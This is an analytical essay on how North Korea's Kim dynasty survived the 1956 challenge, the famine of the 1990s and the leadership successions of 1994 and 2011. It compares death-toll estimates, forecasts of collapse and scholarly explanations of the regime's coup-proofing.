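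Kim signed the 1961 treaty with China within a week of a similar one with Moscow. Later in the decade he criticised both, Moscow for revising Marxism and Beijing for dogmatism, without permanently losing the support of either. In 1956 they had made him back down by acting together. Once they were rivals, each had to consider that too much pressure would drive him towards the other.

In 1961 Kim told an Albanian visitor that the foreigners had come in 1956 "with the intention of cutting off my head" and had left empty-handed. The Soviet and Chinese records suggest that they meant to keep him in office but wanted him to behave better.

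### Parties that did remove their leaders

Other ruling communist parties changed their leaders in these years. In Bulgaria, Vulko Chervenkov lost the premiership in April 1956, and Rákosi fell in July. Both had depended on Moscow's support and lost it. In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out. They had won over the security police and counted their votes before they confronted him. But the leaders of Albania and Romania survived de-Stalinisation, as Kim did, so North Korea was not unique in 1956. It became more unusual later, as Kim removed everyone who might have challenged him again.

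### Whether the critics would have ended totalitarian rule

The critics wanted a better-run communist party. Yi Sang Jo wanted collective leadership and debate under the party's existing rules, according to Person's summary of his letter in North Korean Economy Watch's *NKIDP Document in focus*. These records contain no evidence that he or his allies wanted competing parties or a free press. Yi Pil Gyu, a former first deputy minister of the interior, told Petrov that the education minister, a writer who had helped build Kim's cult, "should be shot".

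A victory would therefore probably have replaced the leader but kept the one-party state. Bulgaria is a fair guide to what might have followed, since Chervenkov's successor, Todor Zhivkov, ran the party until 1989. But a change of leader could have saved many lives. After Stalin died, his successors released most political prisoners and largely stopped killing officials who lost disputes within the party. A similar change in Pyongyang would have counted as an internal check because it would have ended some of the gravest abuses. A collective leadership would also have been much less likely to hand power to Kim's son.

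Replacing Kim could also have gone badly, because a new leader would have inherited the same police and the same hostile border, and might have used both as Kim did.

If Person is right that the critics would have settled for a reformed Kim, the September plenum nearly gave them what they wanted. Kim stayed in office, admitted that the August decisions had been hasty and took his critics back. He then waited until nobody was pressing him and purged them. This milder plan was in effect tried, and it failed. Only removing Kim, or keeping up the foreign pressure for years, had much chance of bringing lasting change.

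### What the purges removed

The new purge began in December 1956, when the party started replacing every member's identity card and officials used the interviews to ask what each member thought of the August critics. Nearly 300 people lost their membership. Between July 1957 and July 1958, the party expelled 3,912 members and another 6,116 died, according to figures from Lankov that Jung-eun Kim cites. The deaths should not be read as executions, because illness and age could easily explain a death rate of about one in 190 in a party of more than 1.1 million members.

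Kim purged Choe Chang Ik and Pak Chang Ok again, then purged people whose only offence was having come from China or the Soviet Union. The families of two of the men who had fled were probably executed. From 1958 investigators extended the search for disloyalty to the whole population, which led to songbun, the hereditary ranking of families by supposed political loyalty.

The last group Kim purged, in May 1967, was the Kapsan group. Named after a district near the Chinese border, it had supplied his guerrillas in the 1930s and helped him purge the other groups in the 1950s. By the mid-1960s its members wanted more consumer goods and objected to a party history in which only Kim had fought the Japanese. They promoted one of their own, Pak Kum Chol, as Kim's successor instead of Kim's younger brother, and commissioned a film about Pak and his devoted wife.

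The people behind the 1956 challenge had known one another for decades, held high office together and had friends in foreign capitals. By the end of 1967, former guerrillas and Kim's relatives held almost all the top posts. The state had also begun to cut its people off from foreign ideas, and Lankov notes in *Lecture 7. The Big Fears of a Small Dictatorship* that it at first aimed mainly to keep out Soviet ones. It allowed no organisation outside official control. A minister who disliked Kim's policies no longer had old comrades to sound out or a friendly embassy he could safely visit.

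## The famine of the 1990s and the revolt that did not come

By the end of 1967, Kim Il Sung had removed everyone in the party who might have opposed him. After that, only ordinary people and the army could have checked the regime from inside the country. Ordinary people had the most reason to rebel in the 1990s, when a famine killed several hundred thousand North Koreans and perhaps as many as a million. Many foreign experts expected the state to collapse, but there was no large uprising and the Kims stayed in power.

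### How the famine happened

North Korea has cold winters and little farmland, but its government wanted the country to grow all its own food. In *Famine in North Korea*, Haggard and Noland (2007) trace this goal to the division of the peninsula, which left the North without the better farmland of the South. To raise yields, farms used large amounts of chemical fertiliser and pesticide and irrigated with electric pumps, so the harvest depended on fuel and working factories.

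The Soviet Union had sold North Korea raw materials at "friendship" prices, far below world market prices. This trade ended when the Soviet Union dissolved, and oil imports from both Russia and China fell steeply. Factories, transport and power stations ran short of fuel. National income fell by almost half between 1990 and 1998, according to Hyungseog Kim's *The Demographic Impacts of Prolonged Famine in North Korea*, a 2011 paper from South Korea's statistical office.

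Between 60% and 70% of the population depended on rations from the Public Distribution System, which sold grain at a token price in amounts that varied with age and job. The state banned private trade in grain. *The DPRK Famine of 1994-2000* (Lee, 2005) reports that a typical worker's daily ration fell from 700 grams to 608 in 1973, 547 in 1987 and 492 in 1992. In 1991, the government began a campaign urging people to eat only two meals a day. In 1994, it reportedly suspended rations in four northern and eastern provinces and stopped other regions from sending them food.

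The government blamed the famine on floods, but the worst of them came in July and August 1995, after it had asked Japan and South Korea for food. Noland (2007), in *Famine in North Korea*, a talk about the book he wrote with Haggard, called the floods a minor cause at best. That may be too dismissive, since the official estimate of the grain lost was 1.2 million tons, about a sixth of the previous year's harvest, though the government had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

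The government also made choices that led to deaths. As foreign aid arrived, it bought less grain abroad and spent the savings on other things. Haggard and Noland calculate that if it had kept imports at their 1993 level, the country could have met normal demand for food throughout the famine. They think the food available even after the cuts could have kept everyone alive if the state had distributed it differently. They warn that the production figures behind these calculations are of poor quality.

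In the autumn of 1995, the state had too little grain for its rations, so it sent the army back to the farms to take grain that farmers had kept for their families. About half of the 1996 maize harvest disappeared, and Noland points out that the floods that year did not hit the maize-growing counties hard enough to explain the loss. The farmers seem to have learned from the seizures, and presumably hid or sold much of the missing maize.

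Hunger was worst in the industrial cities of the north-east, while Pyongyang, where the elite lived, was relatively protected. Haggard and Noland found no evidence that the state deliberately starved particular groups, as Stalin did in Ukraine. They blame the famine on bad information and an unaccountable government. But in January 1996, the government announced that there would be no rations until May and that anyone who stole food or animals would be executed immediately.

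### How many people died

North Korea did not let foreigners properly survey deaths, so researchers have had to estimate the toll indirectly. Robinson, Lee and colleagues (1999), in *Mortality in North Korean migrant households*, interviewed people who had crossed into China. Goodkind and West (2001), in *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, relied on death rates from China's famine of 1958–61 and on measurements of malnourished North Korean children. Hyungseog Kim later compared the results of the 1993 and 2008 censuses, as did Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*.

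| Source | Deaths | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean government | 225,000 | 1995–98 | Official records |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek | 240,000–420,000 | 1990s | Two censuses |
| Hyungseog Kim | 482,000 | 1994–2005 | Two censuses |
| Goodkind and West | 600,000–1 million | 1995–2000 | China's famine and child malnutrition |
| Hwang Jang Yop, a senior defector | 3 million | 1995–97 | Party reports |
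| Korean Buddhist Sharing Movement, an aid group | 3.5 million | 1995–97 | Interviews with migrants |

The figures in all but the last row are estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. The aid group's figure is for all deaths.

The figures in the millions come largely from applying the experience of the worst-hit people to the whole country. Robinson and colleagues interviewed 440 migrants and found that their households had lost an average of 42.8 people per thousand each year from 1995 to 1997. The national death rate in the 1993 census was about 5.5 per thousand. If the whole country had died at the households' rate, there would have been about 2.4 million extra deaths in three years. But most of the migrants came from one north-eastern province, North Hamgyong, and Robinson and colleagues did not extend their result to the rest of the country.

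Even within that province, the migrants were probably worse off than their neighbours. They reported rations of about 30 grams a day at the end of 1997, while Lee calculates from official figures that townspeople in the same region were getting more than 200.

Other high estimates also have problems. Hwang defected in February 1997, so his figure of 1.5 million deaths for that year must have been a forecast. The economist Nicholas Eberstadt inferred 3 million missing people from the number of seats in North Korea's parliament, assuming that each seat represented 30,000 people, but the government had dropped that rule before the 1998 election.

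Goodkind and West's estimate depends on how similar North Korea's famine was to China's. Lee objects that they were quite different. China's famine lasted about three years and mostly killed villagers, while North Korea's lasted at least twice as long and was worse in the towns. China also kept exporting grain, while North Korea asked for aid. These are good reasons to distrust the estimate, but they do not show whether it is too high or too low. In 2011, Goodkind and other colleagues lowered it to between 500,000 and 600,000 deaths.

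The census studies cover the whole country, but they rely on numbers from a government that wanted the toll to look small. The 1993 census also left about 690,000 people, mostly men and probably soldiers, out of its tables by age, so Hyungseog Kim had to adjust for them. His results are hard to reconcile with the migrant survey. If death rates across North Hamgyong had matched those in the migrants' households, the province would have had about 230,000 excess deaths between 1995 and 1997. Kim estimates 183,000 for the whole country in those years. Either the migrants' households were very unusual, or the censuses omit many deaths, or both.

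Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek attribute up to 420,000 deaths to the famine itself, but between 600,000 and 850,000 to worsening living conditions from 1993 to 2008. A total of several hundred thousand deaths seems most likely. One million is possible, and three million is not well supported.

### The forecasts of collapse

Communist governments across Eastern Europe had fallen within months in 1989, and North Korea looked weaker than most of them had been. In 1992, Aidan Foster-Carter, a British specialist, predicted that Korea would reunify "certainly by 2000; probably by 1995". Foster-Carter (1997) admitted he had been wrong about "probably" and was no longer sure about "certainly".

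The best-documented forecast is from a panel of former policymakers, academics and officers that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) convened in late 1997. According to the CIA's *Exploring the Implications of Alternative North Korean Endgames* (1998), most of them doubted that the regime could continue as it was for more than five years, with individual guesses ranging from two years to ten. The CIA wrote that the report was not meant as a prediction, but most of the panel thought the regime would probably be gone, or greatly changed, by 2002.

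*Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (Byman and Lind, 2010) collects several more examples. General Gary Luck, the commander of American forces in Korea, said the North would "disintegrate". The paper dates this remark to 1997, but Luck had left the command in 1996. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave a similar warning in 2000, as did Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, in 2003.

In *Why North Korea Will Muddle Through*, a 1997 article in Foreign Affairs, the economist Marcus Noland argued that the regime would probably avoid both thorough reform and collapse. He expected it to make small adjustments as needed, and neighbours that feared a collapse to help it survive.

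| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Foster-Carter | Reunification by 2000 at the latest | Wrong |
| 1996 | Luck | The country will disintegrate | Wrong so far, but he set no date |
| 1997 | Majority of the CIA panel | The regime probably cannot go on like this beyond 2002 | Wrong |
| 1997 | Noland | The regime will muddle through | Right |
| 2000 | Tenet | Sudden, radical change is possible at any time | Too vague to be wrong |
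| 2003 | Wolfowitz | The country is on the edge of economic collapse | Wrong about the economy, and not a forecast about the regime |

Wolfowitz spoke when the worst was over. Hyungseog Kim puts average growth at around 2% a year from 1999 to 2005, helped by aid.

The CIA's panel considered the reasons the regime might survive. It saw no serious threat to Kim Jong Il's control and no loss of will among the leaders. It also noted that China was determined to prevent a collapse and that South Korea feared the cost of reunification. Some panelists pointed out that the state needed only about $300 million a year in extra foreign currency for food and other essentials, which it could raise through arms sales, smuggling and aid. Most of the panel still thought that the economic decline must bring down the government unless it reformed, and they were sure that Kim would not reform. Kim largely did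 not reform, as they expected, but the government survived.

Analysts who looked at politics instead of the economy did better. *North Korea's Collapse?* (Wampler, 2006), a collection of declassified documents, includes a December 1996 assessment in which the State Department concluded that the food shortage was not causing the regime serious political problems. That judgement was about the near future, so it was easier to get right than a five-year forecast.

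One wrong forecast is weak evidence of bad judgement, since a panelist who gave the regime a 40% chance of surviving until 2002 should not be very surprised that it did. So many forecasts erring in the same direction over a decade is stronger evidence. These forecasts also affected policy. According to one account that Byman and Lind cite, some American officials agreed in 1994 to help supply North Korea with nuclear reactors because they expected it to collapse before anyone had to deliver them.

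### Why hunger did not become revolt

A person who protests alone against a dictatorship achieves almost nothing and may well die for it. Protest makes sense only if many others join in at the same time, so people need some way to find out who shares their anger, agree on what to do and trust each other to do it. Byman and Lind argue that the Kims used three tools to prevent this: social policies that leave no independent groups, control of ideas and information, and force. (They treat the prevention of coups by insiders separately.)

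Revolutions often begin among clergy, students, workers or business owners, because these people already meet and have leaders. In Poland in 1980, striking workers formed an independent trade union with support from the Catholic Church. North Korea had eliminated its clergy and private businesses decades before the famine. The party ran the youth league and the unions, and it placed officials in factories and colleges. When rations stopped, hungry workers in one city had no independent organisation through which to contact those in another.

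The songbun ranking also divided people by sorting families into loyal, wavering and hostile classes. Haggard and Noland report that the state considered only about a quarter of the population reliable, with a core elite of roughly 200,000 people. Songbun influences where a family may live and what work and education its members can get. The state had moved many distrusted families to remote areas in the north and kept Pyongyang for people it trusted, so the people with the most reason to revolt lived far from the government, and those close enough to threaten it had privileges to lose.

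It is less clear that songbun determined who died. *Keeping Kim*, an International Security policy brief by Byman and Lind, claims that the famine mainly devastated the people the state considered least loyal. But a second survey, of 381 migrants, found no significant link between a household's class and whether anyone in it had died (Robinson, Lee and colleagues, *Famine, Mortality, and Migration*, 2001). Most of those households came from the same poor province, so the survey would have missed any effect songbun had by determining where people lived. It did show that families could lose status quickly, as the number of "hostile" households in the sample rose from 29 to 46 between 1995 and 1998.

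Radios and televisions received only state channels, and ordinary people could not travel abroad legally. If a protest broke out in one town, people elsewhere had no reliable way to hear of it. The state blamed the shortages on bad weather and foreign hostility, and called the crisis the Arduous March, after a hard winter that Kim Il Sung's guerrillas had survived in the 1930s. The State Department's analysts thought in 1996 that most people accepted this explanation, but they could hardly have known, since North Koreans who doubted it would not have said so to strangers. If everyone hides their doubts, each doubter may feel alone, which makes revolt less likely even when few people believe the propaganda.

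Every North Korean belongs to an *inminban*, a neighbourhood unit of about thirty to fifty families. Its leader, usually a middle-aged woman, watches for anything improper, and the police make surprise visits to homes. Several security agencies also run informers. According to a rule of North Korean life quoted by Byman and Lind, two people who trust each other may discuss sensitive matters but must stop when a third joins them. A conspiracy is unlikely to grow into a movement when it is unsafe for more than two people to discuss it.

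The state also punishes relatives. Under the "three generations" policy, a dissident's parents, spouse and children may lose their status, be banished or be sent to a prison camp. This deters people who would risk their own lives but not their families'. It also gives families a strong reason to stop a relative from speaking out.

Estimates from the 2000s put the number of political prisoners at about 200,000. A United Nations commission of inquiry, chaired by the Australian judge Michael Kirby, published the most thorough investigation in 2014. North Korea refused to let it in, so the commission relied on public testimony from more than 80 witnesses, about 240 confidential interviews and satellite images. It estimated that four large camps still held between 80,000 and 120,000 political prisoners, and that hundreds of thousands had died in such camps over five decades. Guards starved, tortured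 and executed prisoners, raped women and forced them to have abortions. The commission concluded that these were crimes against humanity, including extermination and enslavement.

The commission also judged officials' conduct in the famine more severely than Haggard and Noland had. It found that officials had committed crimes against humanity when, to protect the political system, they made decisions they knew would worsen starvation. The two views are compatible, because a government can knowingly let people starve without having chosen them as victims.

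These tools did not prevent all protest. Defectors have described demonstrations at a steelworks in Songrim in 1998, after the authorities executed managers who had traded metal for food. In their account, the army sent in tanks and crushed the protest. Nobody outside the country has been able to confirm the details. If the story is roughly true, it fits Byman and Lind's argument, because the protest did not spread beyond one workplace.

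### How far the three tools explain it

Later events in other countries cast some doubt on Byman and Lind's theory and show that surveillance, propaganda and force do not guarantee a regime's survival. Byman and Lind supported the theory with examples from the Middle East and North Africa, where they credited strong security services with keeping dictators in power. Within a year of their article, mass protests had driven out the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. Byman and Lind also cited the Assad family's rule in Syria, which ended in December 2024.

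North Korea used the same tools much more thoroughly. Egyptians had mosques, professional associations, mobile phones and foreign television, and most could expect that one demonstration would not send their parents and children to a camp. Byman and Lind draw a similar distinction between totalitarian states and milder ones where organised dissent is at least thinkable. This distinction is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it leaves few cases for testing it.

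The famine also weakened the state's means of control. Guards and train conductors took bribes, and people travelled without permits to look for food. In December 1996, Kim Jong Il warned that this movement was causing disorder, and the state improvised a network of small detention centres for people it caught. Control was probably weakest in the years when people had the most reason to revolt, so other explanations for why they did not are worth considering.

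Of the explanations for why no revolt came, foreign food aid troubles donors most. Lee estimates that aid supplied about 2.2 million tons of grain between 1995 and 1998, around 14% of what the country ate. The donors' motives were not purely humanitarian. According to a State Department memorandum from December 1996, the United States and South Korea had cooperated to prevent a sudden collapse because of the military risks and economic costs.

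But aid came late. Andrew Natsios, who worked for the charity World Vision during the famine, told a Wilson Center audience that the food arrived after the death rate had begun to fall, though it stabilised the situation and saved many children. Hyungseog Kim's figures put the peak in the death rate somewhat later, in 1997, with 1998 still worse than 1996, which would mean that more of the aid came in time. Either way, the regime got through 1995 and 1996 without much aid. Aid probably helped the government's finances more than it helped public order, since it freed money the government would otherwise have spent on imports. Haggard and Noland see very little evidence that withholding food would have brought the regime down.

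**Flight to China** gave some desperate people an alternative to protest. Robinson and colleagues cite estimates that 50,000 to 150,000 North Koreans were staying there at a time. Nearly 80% of those in their second survey were under 40, the age group from which protesters often come. Even the higher estimate is less than 1% of the population, so flight cannot explain why the rest of the country stayed quiet. It may have mattered more in North Hamgyong, which had only about two million people and supplied most of the migrants. Most migrants had gone to China to find food or work, and more than half said they would go back.

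Private trade worked in a similar way but reached far more people. Trading a coat for maize is more likely to feed a child that week than organising a strike. Haggard and Noland think that the typical household got most of its food from markets by the end of the 1990s; the poorest had less access to them. Among the migrants' households, the share that relied mainly on state rations fell from 51% in 1995 to 4% in 1997. In 1997, about a third lived mainly by buying or bartering, but 44% foraged for wild plants and other food.

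Exhaustion is a plausible explanation for why starving North Koreans did not revolt. They were weak, often ill, and spent their days looking for food. Millions died in the Soviet famine of the early 1930s and tens of millions in China's, and the communist party stayed in power both times, so forecasters who assumed that mass hunger leads to revolution started from a doubtful premise. But if exhaustion had been the main obstacle, revolt would have become more likely after 1998, as people recovered their strength with the famine still fresh in their memory, and no revolt came.

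The three tools and these other explanations are largely compatible. Exhaustion helps explain why no revolt came in the worst years, and trade and flight gave people individual ways to survive. The lack of any independent organisation explains the most, because it applied before, during and after the famine. A successful revolt would have needed two things that hunger alone could not produce: protests in several cities at once, including relatively well-fed Pyongyang, and soldiers who refused to shoot.

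### Whether the markets were a correction

North Korea's leaders did not plan the markets. Households began to sell belongings, grow food on hillsides and trade with China because the state had stopped feeding them. Factories, local party offices and army units did much the same. Relief food added to the trade. Haggard and Noland estimate that 30% or more of it went to the elite, other people donors had not meant to help, and the market. Stolen grain was extremely valuable during the famine, but only if the thief could sell it, so some powerful people also wanted markets.

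The government tolerated this trade because it could not replace it. It relaxed the rules on private plots in 1995, allowed more private gardening in 1998 and partly accepted the markets in its 2002 reforms. In that sense, ordinary people did force a correction. The state had punished private grain trading for decades but gave way because millions of people broke the law at once.

North Korean traders wanted to eat, and they had no organisation or spokesman to bargain for anything more, such as the release of prisoners or an end to collective punishment. By contrast, when Lenin's government stopped seizing grain and let peasants sell their surplus in March 1921, it was giving way to people who had weapons and could make demands. Peasants had risen up, and sailors were in armed revolt at the Kronstadt naval base.

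The markets were therefore a real concession but not a check, since the regime and its gravest abuses continued. They may even have made the regime safer, because people who fed themselves no longer had to demand food from the state. The government also tried to take the concession back by banning private trade in grain in 2005, but the markets soon returned. *Turning Back the Clock* (Noland 2024) describes more recent legal changes that give the party and the state more control over food, so that access to it again depends on political status.

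## The deaths of two leaders and the handling of rivals

Even a ruler whom neither colleagues nor a starving public can remove will eventually die. 80,000 Hours illustrates this "succession problem" with the Soviet Union, which collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. North Korea lost leaders in 1994 and 2011. Both times a son took over, kept the system and removed potential rivals.

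### Why successors are supposed to soften

*The totalitarian threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, considers whether a totalitarian world order could last. In extracts he posted on Econlib in 2005, he observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, and asks whether they had to be or whether the world was lucky. Hitler lost a war, but the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died, although nobody had defeated either state. One of Caplan's readers later summarised his view as being that the successors lost their nerve, and could have held on for much longer if they had been as ruthless as the founders.

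Contact with richer countries makes this worse and creates what Caplan calls the "totalitarian dilemma". To last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it. But as long as freer countries exist, it must either fall dangerously behind or let its future leaders learn from those countries, and what they see there demoralises them. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, so Caplan considers moves towards world government dangerous.

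Caplan's blog post *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* discusses an exchange between two readers about whether family rule can keep a dictator's successors from being milder than he was. KevinDC argued that the first dictator wins power by being the most ruthless and then spends his reign eliminating anyone nearly as ruthless, so someone milder inherits, but that a dynasty can avoid this by picking an equally brutal son. John Alcorn replied that a ruler has few sons to choose from, and that the children of an exceptionally brutal man will probably be closer to average.

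Caplan sided mostly with Alcorn. He thinks bloodthirsty believers tend to rise in revolutions and cautious careerists in settled regimes. Inheritance selects least for cruelty, because an heir does not have to fight his way up. Hereditary dictators should therefore be the most likely to give up power peacefully, and the main worry is that an adviser will turn a weak heir into a figurehead. On this reasoning, North Korea should have softened more easily than other totalitarian states.

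### The heir of 1994

Kim Il Sung tried to prolong his life by spending public money on longevity research and having transfusions of blood from young Koreans. He also prepared an heir unusually early. The leadership privately accepted Kim Jong Il as successor in February 1974, and his father announced the choice in 1980.

Kim Jong Il used those years to take over much of the state. He ran the party department that controls appointments, promotions and discipline, which let him build a network of followers and read the party's intelligence on its own members. Byman and Lind write that he moved against possible opponents and began touring farms and factories, while the media praised him as they had praised only his father. The personality cult grew to include his mother, who had fought with the guerrillas in Manchuria.

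Kim Jong Il also had potential rivals in his family. His uncle Kim Yong Ju, once the likely successor, dropped out of public life in the mid-1970s. His half-brother Kim Pyong Il went to Europe in 1988 and served as an ambassador there for the next three decades. Neither had a chance to build a following in Pyongyang.

When Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, aged 82, his son Kim Jong Il already commanded the army and had been the heir for twenty years. Kim Jong Il waited until 1997 to take the party's top title and never took the presidency, which the state reserved for his dead father. During the famine, he relied increasingly on the army. His "military-first" policy made the National Defence Commission, which he chaired, the most powerful body in the country, and generals replaced party officials in his entourage.

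Dictators outside monarchies rarely hand power to a relative. Woo's *Personalist Dictatorship and Political Roles of the Military in North Korea* cites a count by the political scientist Jason Brownlee, who found only nine such handovers among 258 autocratic transitions between 1946 and 2006. Many of the other rulers presumably never tried to install a relative, so the count does not show how often such attempts fail.

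### The heir of 2011

Kim Jong Il did not prepare his succession until he had a stroke in August 2008, when he was in his mid-sixties and none of his sons held a significant post. He chose his youngest son, Kim Jong Un.

| | Kim Jong Il | Kim Jong Un |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen privately | 1974 | By early 2009 |
| Introduced to the public as heir | 1980 | September 2010 |
| Took command of the army | 1991 | December 2011 |
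| Age on taking power | About 53 | About 27 |
| Preparation | 20 years | About 3 years |

In an article published in the summer of 2010, Byman and Lind warned that the regime had not prepared for a smooth transfer of power. They thought that Kim Jong Il needed at least to name an heir and build a cult around him. If Kim died suddenly before doing so, the elite might divide, the security forces might not know whose orders to follow, and the regime could collapse.

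*Elite Management Before Autocratic Leader Succession* (Goldring and Ward, 2023) collects evidence that the regime had done more by then to prepare for Kim Jong Un's succession than outsiders could see. A propaganda campaign for Kim Jong Un began inside the army in December 2008. Soldiers and security officials had to swear allegiance to him in early 2009, and the heads of several security agencies began reporting to him later that year. Some analysts think he ordered the 2010 attacks on the *Cheonan* and Yeonpyeong Island, partly to test whether the army would obey him.

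Even so, many experts expected trouble when Kim Jong Il died in December 2011. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser on Asia, wrote in the New York Times that the regime would collapse within weeks or months. A Hoover Institution comment written within days of the death called the heir's grooming incomplete. *The Death of Kim Jong Il and North Korea's Broken Dynasty* (2018), from the American human rights group HRNK, argues that Kim Jong Il bungled the transfer of power by delaying it.

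Cha's forecast was wrong. Byman and Lind's warning was conditional, and Kim Jong Il did most of what they had said was necessary before he died. The regime survived this succession partly because he lived for another three years after his 2008 stroke. If the stroke had killed him, the succession would have been a real test of the warning.

A contested succession might not have checked the regime, however. When the South Korean dictator Park Chung-hee was assassinated in 1979, his prime minister became president without a power base of his own. Within seven weeks General Chun Doo-hwan had seized control, and South Koreans waited until 1987 for a free presidential election. Kim Jong Il's death could have checked the regime only if the elite had divided and the winners had wanted milder rule, or at least needed public support.

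### The study of 1,573 appearances

Goldring and Ward asked how Kim Jong Il had used those three years. Their theory, published in *World Politics*, is that an ageing dictator should promote people from outside his inner circle rather than leave his heir dependent on his closest men, who are strong enough to control or overthrow a beginner. The newly promoted owe their importance to the succession and have had little time to build followings of their own.

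This is hard to test because dictators usually plan successions in response to what is happening among their elites, which makes it difficult to separate cause from effect. Goldring and Ward argue that the stroke avoids this problem, since elite politics did not cause it. For all 1,573 public events that Kim Jong Il attended between July 1994 and November 2011, such as factory visits, army inspections and party ceremonies, they recorded which officials state media listed beside him. They then took the 161 officials who had appeared at least twice and sorted them by main job. Because Kim Jong Il had ruled mainly through the army, they treated military men as insiders and party officials as outsiders.

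| Main job | Average share of events attended before the stroke | After the stroke | Change in likelihood of attending, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 2.8% | 7.2% | 71% higher |
| Military | 6.6% | 5.6% | 29% lower, not statistically significant |
| Cabinet | 1.5% | 2.8% | 13% higher, not statistically significant |

The last column adjusts for an official's age and sex and for how long Kim Jong Il had been in power. Party officials' raw attendance rose by more than 150%. Much of that rise probably had other causes, but a large increase remains after these adjustments. Goldring and Ward also tried dividing the data at January 2004, when Kim Jong Il's hold on power was firmest by one measure, and at the first nuclear test in October 2006. Party officials did not appear significantly more often after either date.

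They then followed the party officials' careers up to December 2013. According to the lists in their article, 18 of the 29 officials who had become more prominent held important posts under Kim Jong Un, compared with 7 of the 39 who had not. The 18 included men who monitored other officials, supervised the army for the party and ran propaganda.

The evidence that attendance changed is convincing, but the explanation for the change is less certain. Kim Jong Il might have been guarding himself against a coup while he was weak, or he might have become more interested in policies that party officials handled. Goldring and Ward answer that he purged few military men, and that party officials also attended military events more often, which a new interest in civilian policy would not explain. They acknowledge that nobody can observe his motives and that their study does not show that this strategy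 kept the regime in power.

Sorting people by job is also a crude way of finding outsiders. Kim Kyong Hui, one of the 18, was Kim Jong Il's sister and had run a party department since 1987. Two others had been party secretaries since the early 1990s. Some of these people look more like trusted veterans than newcomers who owed their positions to the heir.

Goldring, in *The Kims Aren't Just Looking at Things*, concludes that the more prominent civilians prevented the generals from vetoing Kim Jong Un's policies or making him their puppet. Caplan thought weak hereditary rulers faced this danger. The four senior military and security men who walked along one side of Kim Jong Il's hearse in December 2011 had all lost their main posts or vanished from view within about a year. The best known was Ri Yong Ho, the chief of the general staff, whom Kim Jong Un purged in July 2012.

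### How the regime guards against coups

Both heirs also inherited a system that made a coup very difficult. Byman and Lind describe three tools that keep insiders loyal or powerless, in addition to those that prevent popular revolt.

The first is co-optation, which means buying the support of people who could be dangerous. Byman and Lind estimate that the group that mattered to Kim Jong Il had between 200 and 5,000 people. Its members got homes in Pyongyang, red meat and leather shoes from special shops, foreign cars and watches, and sometimes a position in a trading company that earned hard currency. The army had its own economy, estimated at a quarter or more of national income. It eventually got nuclear weapons too, which gave its generals prestige even though their soldiers were hungry and their tanks were old.

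The regime needs foreign currency for these rewards, and some of it has come from foreign governments. Byman and Lind estimate that South Korea, the United States, China and Japan provided more than $6 billion in aid from the late 1990s to 2010. Some of it was cash, including a payment from the South Korean government for Kim Jong Il's attendance at a summit in 2000. A party office known as Room 39 also raised foreign currency by exporting gold and fish and, reportedly, drugs and counterfeit money. A general who joined a coup therefore risked losing his rewards immediately, even if he would gain from the coup in the long run.

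Coup-proofing means arranging armies, police and appointments so that insiders cannot combine against the ruler. The Kims gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and to the families of Kim Il Sung's guerrillas. Graduates of the Mangyongdae Revolutionary School held about 30% of Politburo seats. Several security agencies watched the army and one another, and each reported to Kim Jong Il through a different superior. A Guard Command of about 50,000 men, with its own tanks and aircraft, protected him from the regular army, and a separate force of about 70,000 defended the capital. Large troop movements need consent from more than one chain of command, so a plotter would have to recruit people whose job is to report him.

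These methods weaken the army. Officers rise through loyalty more than skill, and commanders who hardly talk to one another will coordinate badly in a war. Byman and Lind therefore expect North Korean forces to fight poorly.

These tools may result from a regime's strength rather than cause it, since a weak ruler could not impose them. Byman and Lind accept part of this objection but argue that informers and divided commands do make plotting harder. The best evidence would be a serious plot that the system had defeated, and there are two possible cases from the 1990s. Around 1992, according to defectors and South Korean press reports, officers who had studied at Soviet military academies planned a coup, and the regime discovered and purged them. In 1995 it broke up the Sixth Corps, an army unit in the famine-stricken north-east, after what was by some accounts a planned mutiny.

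Neither story is well established. Most of the sources heard them second-hand, the accounts differ on who was involved and what they wanted, and some analysts think the Sixth Corps affair was about corruption. Rulers also invent plots to justify purges. If the first story is true, it supports Caplan, because the suspects were the officers who had spent time abroad.

### Jang Song Thaek and Kim Jong Nam

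Jang Song Thaek, Kim Kyong Hui's husband, was Kim Jong Un's uncle by marriage. His career shows how the rewards that kept insiders loyal could also make one of them dangerous. Kim Jong Il purged him in 2004 and sentenced him to hard labour, but he was back at public events by January 2006. After Kim Jong Il's stroke, he became one of the most prominent officials beside the heir. He ran a powerful party department, had many clients and controlled valuable trade with China.

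In December 2013 guards pulled Jang Song Thaek from his seat at a party meeting, and state media published the pictures. Four days later a military court sentenced him to death, and the state executed him at once. State media said he had confessed to planning a coup, but a confession obtained in those conditions proves very little. The published charges also included clapping half-heartedly for Kim Jong Un. Dozens and perhaps hundreds of Jang's associates disappeared around the same time, according to Caplan's review of *The Great Successor*, a biography of Kim Jong Un by the journalist Anna Fifield.

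World Politics Review's *One-Family Rule* took the events around Jang, the regime's second-ranking figure, as proof that the succession had been less orderly than it looked. Goldring and Ward describe a more common reading, that his execution showed Kim Jong Un was now secure. Both readings can be true, since Kim may have faced a real competitor for two years and then beaten him. Jang's case doesn't fit Goldring and Ward's theory well. They expected the people Kim Jong Il promoted to be safe allies because they lacked networks of their own, but Jang had spent decades building one.

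A policy dispute probably doesn't explain Jang's death. Caplan notes that Kim Jong Un later carried out much of Jang's programme of cautious economic reform, as Stalin adopted Trotsky's economic plan after purging him.

Kim Jong Nam, Kim Jong Un's elder half-brother, was a rival because he belonged to the ruling family, although he had no known following in Pyongyang. He had lived abroad since 2001, when Japanese officials caught him entering Japan on a false passport, and he had told Japanese journalists that he opposed a third generation of family rule. A foreign government or a group of plotters could have offered him as an alternative leader.

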